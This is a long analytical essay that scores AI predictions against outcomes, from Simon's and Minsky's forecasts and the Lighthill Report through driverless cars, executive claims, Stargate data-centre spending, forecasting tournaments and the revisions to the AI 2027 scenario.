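| A computer will write music that critics consider to have considerable aesthetic value | Nobody agreed on a test | Too vague |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Computer models became influential, but most theories are not about programs | Probably missed |

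The outcomes for chess and the theorem come from Sullivan's *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (1997), which notes that the program proved the Robbins result but did not discover it, since a mathematician had posed the problem in the 1930s. If the program must also discover the theorem, the prediction came true only in recent years, when AI systems began to produce important new theorems regularly. The psychology prediction also depends on its exact wording. The blog Conversable Economist (2020) quotes it without its last few words, so that any "qualitative statements" would fulfil it, and psychologists were already writing many of those in 1957.

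In a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons. Computers did master chess, as he had predicted, but it took four times as long as he had said it would.

*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, quoted Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years", or between 1973 and 1978. Nobody built one in that time. Minsky later maintained that Darrach had misquoted him, and the article does get Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him Ronald. But Darrach also asked other researchers, who commonly predicted it would take 15 years, and that forecast failed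 too. By 1982, according to American Heritage, Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

Researchers soon lost funding because results had disappointed. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside AI, to review the field. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) concluded that no part of AI had produced "the major impact that was then promised". Lighthill found that machine translation had absorbed enormous sums with very little useful result. He also reported letters from respected scientists who thought in 1972 that all-purpose intelligence on a human scale was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Britain's academic establishment, including the council, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

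Lighthill blamed much of the failure on the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets larger. If each further move in a game multiplies the positions to check by 30, a computer a thousand times as fast can look only about two moves further ahead. Exponential growth in computing power can therefore produce slow growth in capability, unless researchers find a way to ignore most of the possibilities.

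Lighthill's own expectations have proved wrong. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach" and saw poor prospects for commercially useful machine translation. Ordinary phones now do both. He fairly described what the methods of 1972 could do, but he treated their limits as limits on the whole field.

Japan's Fifth Generation project received its funding but did not deliver most of the promised results. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran it from 1982 to 1992 to develop computers that could draw inferences from stored knowledge. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Two years in, the project had drastically cut back its goals for vision, speech and translation, according to *Japan's Fifth Generation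 Project* (Laws, 1984), which summarizes a New York Times report. According to a second New York Times report, reproduced in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* (Watkins), the project ended with many of its goals missed, Japan's computer industry did not want the technology, and the government offered the software free to anyone. Tech Monitor reported that most of the manufacturers involved built only one-off prototypes.

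Specialists judged the project more favourably. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the enormous gains from running many processors in parallel. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argued that critics had applied the wrong test, because the project's purpose was basic research for the international community and never industrial competitiveness. This defence is only partly right. The goals that Shapiro (1992) had recorded ten years earlier do include original research that would benefit other countries, but the "ultimate goal" was to develop hardware and software suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade, and the project missed it.

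### Did experts predict any better than others?

People remember spectacular failures, so a fair test needs a larger sample. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) expected such AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

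But the comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their data did not divide people into experts and non-experts at all. They had apparently misread a column that recorded how each prediction was made, and "expert authority" was one of the methods. Ray Kurzweil and four other people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong supplied a new breakdown by profession:

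| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do seem to differ, although the data are very sparse and cannot show whose predictions were better. The original finding was corrected, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, still repeated it nine years later.

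The 15 failures are also weaker evidence than they look. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction with an earlier date had failed, and the later predictions had not yet come due. The failures therefore can't be used to estimate how many of the later predictions will fail. Even so, many predictors chose dates close enough to be exciting but too far away for anyone to check soon.

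Published predictions may also make researchers look more optimistic than they were. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, finds a bias towards early dates, because optimists are more likely to become experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI before 2014, but Armstrong and Sotala's data appear to count the whole survey as one prediction. The field as a whole therefore did not share Minsky's prediction of three to eight years, and it is unfair to hold that prediction against more cautious researchers.

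### Driverless cars

Between 2015 and 2019, several companies gave dates for cars that would drive themselves:

| Company and date of promise | Commitment | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla's cars still needed a driver's supervision in 2017 | Missed on schedule |
| Ford, August 2016 | Large numbers of fully autonomous cars for ride-hailing in 2021 | Ford closed its driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022 | Missed |
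| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | Limited paid service in San Francisco from 2022, then withdrawal in 2024 | Missed |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 new cars within two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | More than half a million rides a week in November 2026 | Late, and still incomplete |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Small service in Austin from June 2025, at first with an employee in each car | Missed on schedule |

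Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. It now provides half a million rides a week, or about 71,000 a day, which is 7% of the daily number it mentioned in 2018. Investors who relied on that number would have been badly misled, but a critic who concluded in 2021 that driverless taxis were unrealistic would also have been wrong within a few years.

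The service also seems to be safer than human driving. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 because several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to the same article. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, and continued on city streets.

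The promise has come true in some cities and on some roads. But companies' promises in 2016 were usually broader, and most of the companies that made them have since withdrawn.

### What executives promised for 2025 and 2026

Recent claims have much shorter deadlines, which makes them easier to check.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed in general, but true at some companies by Amodei's account |
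| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Agents arrived, but the rest is too vague |
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Julian Schrittwieser, September 2025 | Models will work on their own for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | Met early, measured by time horizon |
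| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's account |

In March 2025, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might write essentially all of it in twelve. He did not say whose code he meant, and most listeners would have understood a much broader claim than the one he made that October, when he said the 90% figure was now true within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. A company's own count also depends on what it includes, such as whether a line counts as AI-written if an engineer accepted it and then rewrote half of it. Still, AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei was right about what was coming in his own industry, though he was wrong about the date and how widely it would happen.

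Altman, who runs OpenAI, was more careful and used the word "may". Companies did start using agents in 2025, especially for programming. Whether those agents "materially" changed any company's output depends on how much change counts as material, which he never specified.

Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, has given several dates for AI smarter than any human. In July 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than people in less than five years, so by mid-2025. In March 2024 he predicted the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he predicted the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. He missed the first two dates, since at the end of 2025 the best models still failed half the time on programming tasks that take a person about five hours. But over five and a half years, his predicted date moved back by only about one and a half to two and a half years, whereas a forecast that was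 always five years away would have moved by the full five and a half. His predicted date is therefore getting closer, though this doesn't show that the latest one is right.

Schrittwieser's prediction did better. In February 2026, several months before the deadline, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at well over eight hours. A strict critic could still call the prediction only partly fulfilled, because the estimate was very uncertain and an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean the model can work alone for eight hours. The measurement is more credible because an outside group made it.

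Whether OpenAI met its goal of building an AI research intern is harder to judge. When Altman announced the goal in October 2025, he conceded that the company might totally fail to reach it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that it had succeeded. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published that November, estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Human interns also fail at much of what they try, so the word "intern" is defensible. But OpenAI chose the word, measured the performance and announced the result, and a company could have claimed success with considerably lower figures.

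### Stargate and OpenAI's computing commitments

Promises of resources are hard to check because the figures combine money that companies have announced, contracts they have signed and equipment they have paid for. The best-known case is Stargate, a project to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. Such promises should still be easier to check than promises about intelligence, since satellite photographs can show whether a building exists.

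| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500 billion over four years, with $100 billion to start immediately | Announced |
| September 2025 | More than $400 billion over three years, for 7 gigawatts (GW) | Announced, with some contracts |
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion over eight years, for all OpenAI's computing | Described by OpenAI as commitments |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion by 2030, for all OpenAI's computing | Revised target |
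| August 2026 | A 20-year lease on a 10 GW campus in Ohio | Contracted |
| November 2026 | 0.8 GW in operation at Abilene, Texas, costing about $31 billion | Built |

Even people who follow the industry confuse these categories. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* reported in September 2025 that the Abilene site was operational and could deliver 5.5 GW, but that figure was the planned capacity of several sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the site's first building became fully operational only that month. The Constellation article also reported that the partners were on course to secure the full $500 billion and have 10 GW "committed" by the end of 2025. That target is too vague to score, because a commitment can be anything from a press release to a signed loan.

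#### From $1.4 trillion to $600 billion

Futurism, citing CNBC, described OpenAI's February 2026 target of $600 billion over five years as well under half of its original commitment of $1.4 trillion over eight years. The comparison is a little unfair because the periods differ. If OpenAI had planned to spend the $1.4 trillion evenly, $875 billion would have fallen in the first five years, and the new target would be a cut of about 31%. If it had planned to spend more in the later years, the cut would be smaller still.

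OpenAI's income may have been part of the reason. The company reportedly missed an internal target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI is 'strongly positioned,' says Wedbush's Dan Ives*).

OpenAI also moved from building data centres to renting them (Hsiao 2026, *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*). It has leased a 10 GW campus in Ohio from SB Energy, a company owned by SoftBank (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). The chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and to back the financing for only part of the campus. That part is 5 GW according to Kanchwala (*OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*) and 4.25 GW according to Lilly (2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*). The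 lease is a much firmer promise than an announcement, but it doesn't mean anyone has secured the money for all 10 GW.

#### What is running

The companies built the first two buildings at Abilene in 12 months, faster than any other project measured by the research firm Cleanview (*OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*). Then power and cooling failures took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) put the operating capacity at only about 200 megawatts (MW) and moved the expected start of the last two buildings from July to November. By November the site had reached its full 824 MW, slightly more than the city of San Diego draws on average. It is the third-largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*).

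OpenAI had also planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, but it dropped the expansion, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site, according to Epoch AI. Other sites are further behind. The Shackelford site had no computing power online in July 2026, and Epoch AI projects completion at the end of 2028 (*OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, 2026). The New Mexico site was still under construction in September, and its projected timeline also runs to late 2028 (Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, 2026).

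Abilene's 824 MW counts only the power for computers. Adding cooling and other equipment, at the ratio in Epoch AI's April estimate, brings the total to about 1.2 GW. That is 12% of the 10 GW that the partners wanted to have committed by the end of 2025. Abilene's estimated cost is 6% of the $500 billion, with almost half of the four years gone. Including spending on unfinished sites would raise that share. The partners have until January 2029 to spend the $500 billion, but they would have to build far faster to do so. Abilene has done well compared with green hydrogen projects, where companies completed 7% of announced capacity on time. The original Abilene site is complete, though it finished a few months behind schedule.

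The size of a company's announcements has been a poor guide to how much working equipment it has. The two largest data centres in Epoch AI's ranking are one that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at 1,037 MW, and xAI's Colossus 2, at 946 MW. Musk was wrong about superhuman AI by 2025 but has built data centres quickly, so his record on predicting AI's abilities is not much help in judging his promises about construction, or the reverse.

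#### Whose money it is

Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and OpenAI pays to use them, so adding Oracle's construction costs to OpenAI's payments counts much of the same computing power twice. Announcements also differ in what they include. OpenAI plans to spend $30 billion on a 3.2 GW site in Georgia (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*). At Abilene's cost per gigawatt, the site would need about $80 billion, even if the 3.2 GW includes cooling. The $30 billion therefore probably leaves out most of the chips.

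The plans are still changing. In November 2026 OpenAI announced further commitments on energy, water and infrastructure costs (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (Radar Digital 2026) reports that the company was also discussing whether to revise its expected capacity for 2027, after candidates who favour restrictions on data centres won elections.

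### Late promises and false ones

A promise includes its date. If advocates can defend a late prediction by saying it will come true eventually, no prediction that something will happen can ever be proven wrong, including Minsky's forecast of three to eight years. For an investor, or a student choosing a career, a delay of 30 years is as bad as a false promise.

Promises about what computers would one day do, such as playing chess or driving a taxi, have often come true late, while promises about what a particular organisation would do have more often failed outright. Critics are therefore wrong to treat a missed date as evidence that the thing is impossible. Ford never ran its robotaxis and the Fifth Generation project never produced the computers that industry wanted, but other people built driverless taxis and computers that reason. Similarly, the internet kept growing after the telecom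 bubble burst and WorldCom collapsed. These are well-known cases and not a random sample, but they suggest that the overpromising objection is stronger against a company's schedule than against a forecast that AI will eventually have a large impact.

The objection is also stronger where promoters judge themselves. Simon declared his own predictions a success, and OpenAI decided that its own agents qualified as interns. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that a model had solved mathematics problems when it had only found existing solutions. Critics can change their standards just as easily, for instance by deciding, after a computer won at chess, that chess never required intelligence. Other people can check the result of the Kasparov match, the number of rides Waymo provides and the power running at Abilene, so neither side has much room to reinterpret them.

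OpenAI's next research goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the company agreed now with an outside evaluator on which tasks such a system must complete, and how often, the result would be much more informative than another announcement.

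## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Forecasting researchers ask many people the same numerical questions and fix in advance how each one will resolve, whereas promoters choose when to make a prediction and can often decide afterwards what they meant. Several such research exercises have covered AI since 2022, and enough of their questions have resolved to compare the forecasts with what happened.

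### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters, who have proven records of predicting world events, or experts in relevant subjects. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants deliberated in four stages and had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

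By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
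| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One in ten of the events that a good forecaster considers 10% likely should happen, so giving a low probability to something that happens isn't necessarily a mistake. But all four of these events happened. If they had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about one in 500. They were closely related, though, because language models improved faster than expected and this raised all four results. The results in the table are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

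Participants in the same tournament made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Their median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture directly from the air were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes a year, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount of 0.01 million tonnes.

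In the tournament, domain experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Applying a fixed discount to all forecasts of new technology would have improved the climate forecasts and made the AI ones worse, and trusting the optimists would have done the reverse. The tournament therefore supports neither as a general rule. A forecaster needs a reason specific to the technology to expect an error in one direction.

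Individual participants also failed to beat two very simple methods, assuming no change and continuing the current trend. This gives only limited support to extrapolation, because many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both methods do well on questions like those. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not clearly beat extrapolating the trend.

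### One-year forecasts of tests and revenue

In late 2024 the group AI Digest asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly at an early stage of their careers in AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

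| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
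| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These enthusiasts predicted test results much more accurately than the tournament's participants had, though their forecasts were too low for some tests and too high for another. They overestimated public concern about technology more than threefold and underestimated revenue by almost half.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third, registered predictions on 13 December 2024 and later reviewed them on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra also underestimated revenue, predicting $17 billion, a little over half the true figure. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting figure. Cotra's growth rate, applied to a better estimate of $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, would have produced about $24 billion, which is still too low. Cotra's predictions were too high for nearly every test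 except FrontierMath, where OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% about a week after the predictions were registered.

Cotra judged that in 2025 AI test scores fell short of expectations and commercial use exceeded them, although critics often suppose that test scores run ahead of commercial use. Her assessment is evidence against the idea that people who follow AI closely always exaggerate its commercial prospects, but it is not evidence about AI's impact.

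### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a three-year panel that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. Every month the institute surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. Few of the questions have resolved, but on the resolved questions about capability tests, most panellists underestimated AI's progress.

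In a survey that ended on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Earlier models had solved three in total, but no single model had solved more than one. The forecast was still far too low, but two or three problems account for most of the apparent five-year error.

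The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons are more informative. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to predict the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

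Simple extrapolation would have been more accurate than the panel's forecast. At the doubling time of 131 days that METR had measured since 2023, a horizon of 1.5 hours in late April would grow to almost six hours by the end of December. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. At the same doubling time, a three-hour horizon would reach eight hours in about six months. The panel's forecasts implied an abrupt slowdown, much as the International Energy Agency's did for solar power, and the panel would have needed a reason to expect one.

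Todd (2026) makes several other comparisons in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters on the panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Benjamin Todd, who is also on the panel, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 94% in September 2026. The largest error came from a different survey, conducted in December 2024, in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026.

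Todd had argued publicly that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so the conclusion that most people were too cautious suits Todd's own position. But Todd also reports forecasts that were nearly right or may have been too high. Panellists who expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025 were not far from the actual 5.7%, and Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026 may be too high. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Forecasters have been least accurate about what AI systems can do and rather more accurate about what has changed outside the AI companies.

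### Whether short-term accuracy carries over

How well people forecast 2025 has given little guidance about whose views on 2040 to adopt. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later.

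One reason is that people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a forecaster who expects human-level AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, a company founder who expects it to take decades. A rise in test scores would not settle their disagreement, because Erdil could expect the same rise and still think AI would be unable to do most of a job.

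The longest-range questions may also be hard to settle when they come due. One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The panel's AGI question depends on whether more than half the panellists will agree that such AI exists. Experts on average expect that agreement around 2050, if it happens this century. Both questions require forecasting people's opinions as well as technology. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030, so until then there is very little direct evidence about how well anyone forecasts AI five or more years ahead.

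### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, made a much more specific forecast than any survey. It describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates programming and then AI research, and it ends with superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, before the end of 2027. Its main forecasters were Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and Lifland.

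Many readers took the title as a confident date, but 2027 was the forecasters' most likely year, or mode, and not their median. The two differ because AI might arrive a few years after the most likely date or many decades after it, but cannot arrive before the present. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. On the podcast episode AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the group tried to choose the likeliest outcome on the main questions and then had to fill in details that were each improbable. They gave only about a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the scenario's AI systems develop, for example. The whole story was therefore almost certain not to come true, and a fair test has to look at its separate predictions:

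| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The last row comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Todd et al., February 2026), in which forecasters at the AI Futures Project graded their own predictions. They estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario and concluded that progress was at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

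The 65% depends on how the group combined its results. Seven of its 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the group averaged by category to stop them from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. By August 2026 the group had revised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Some of this increase reflects new data, but the group had also dropped its oldest predictions from the calculation. These included the mid-2025 test scores, which it had expected to rise by 13 percentage points but which rose by only 2.5. The group also acknowledged that, contrary to its predictions, China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort and public concern about AI had not risen in the survey the group had chosen.

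The State of AI Report, an investor-run annual review, has also graded its own predictions, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it has made since 2018. A hit rate of about half could be excellent or poor, depending on how surprising the predictions were. Forecasts given as probabilities, as in the 2022 tournament, are more useful because scoring them can reward bold predictions that prove correct and penalise false confidence.

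#### Objections to the model

Critics objected more to the model behind the scenario than to its individual predictions. The model estimated when AI would become a superhuman programmer, partly by extrapolating METR's time horizons. The forecasters gave about 40% of the weight to ordinary exponential growth and another 40% to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

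T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

With T at 4.5 months, the first ten doublings take 29 months and the next ten take about ten more. The total never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings there are, so on this curve the time horizon becomes infinite within four years whatever its starting value. An AI system that started a thousand times weaker would be less than a year behind.

A curve like this can be a reasonable approximation for a year or two, but it makes an early date almost inevitable, whatever today's systems can do. The forecasters had also at first allowed for no uncertainty in the crucial 10%. They accepted some of the criticism. Lifland later let the figure vary, and the group admitted that a graph it had circulated did not show a typical result of its model. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 66% of the speed shown on that graph, but at 104% of the speed shown on a corrected one.

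By August 2026 the group itself had written that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", mainly because nobody knows how long a horizon an AI system would need to replace a company's programmers. It added two methods, one extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers and the other extrapolating revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave about the same date. But the forecasters had to guess the key numbers in each, and conceded they might unconsciously have chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views.

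One such guess can also make a forecast too late, as it did in Cotra's 2020 model of when AI would transform the world. According to Scott Alexander's review of the model, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she assumed that better methods would improve efficiency by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate multiplies efficiency by less than four and the actual rate by about 240. Cotra had taken the lower figure mainly from research on a fairly easy task, where most of the improvements had already happened, and had named it as the least certain part of the model.

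### Later dates, then earlier ones

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published how their forecasts have changed, which few forecasters do. The table shows the dates by which each gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work. The dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, except for the April 2026 forecasts, which come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

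| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Newspapers reported the later forecast dates published in January 2026 as a retreat, often by comparing the old most likely year with the new median. This exaggerated the change, but over nine months the medians had still moved later by about three or four years.

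In November 2026 the group's forecast returned to 2027. METR had just estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, a level the scenario had placed five months later. Less than three months before the update, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The group now expects AI in 2027 that could replace a company's entire research staff, and gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

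Such a surprise suggests that the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues say so and discuss possible reasons. But one of their new estimates, February 2027, still comes from that model, using only the few simulated futures that match METR's figure. That estimate deserves less weight than their simpler extrapolations, which give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are changing their minds too quickly. METR studied how AI helps with AI research, but faster research does not show that the resulting systems will soon master law, medicine or management, where good training data may be harder to collect. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic sped up partly by giving its researchers more computing power for experiments. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Tadepalli calculates, the company would rather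 lose 98% of its researchers than its AI models. Answers from OpenAI's researchers imply a gain of only 1.3 times, but that figure is probably too low for this purpose because OpenAI asked them to compare its newest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI.

Less sceptical observers also do not go as far as the group. Davidson takes METR's report as strong evidence that companies will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a fully automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz thinks many people are only now making changes that earlier evidence already justified.

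#### Responsiveness or instability

Critics could fairly doubt a forecast date that moves from 2027 to 2030 and back within two years. Part of the movement occurs because small changes in the estimated growth rate shift the date a lot. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4, after METR had revised its test and measured several new models. If the goal is ten doublings away, that change alone brings it 15 months closer. This looks like a proper response to evidence. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon an AI programmer would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. That second change was a matter of judgement, and it brings the goal about six months closer still at the new pace.

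Adding up the squared changes in a forecaster's probability gives a rough check for overreaction. If the forecaster starts with a probability p and always responds correctly to evidence, the total will average p(1 − p) by the time the answer is known. In January 2025, Kokotajlo gave about even odds of AGI by some point in 2027, so the expected total was 0.25. Suppose the probability fell to 20% a year later and was back at 50% in November 2026. Those two changes add 0.18, and the changes from 50% to a definite answer will add another 0.25 on average. The total of 0.43 is well above 0.25, which suggests some overreaction. But the 20% is only a guess, and a single forecast can exceed the average by chance.

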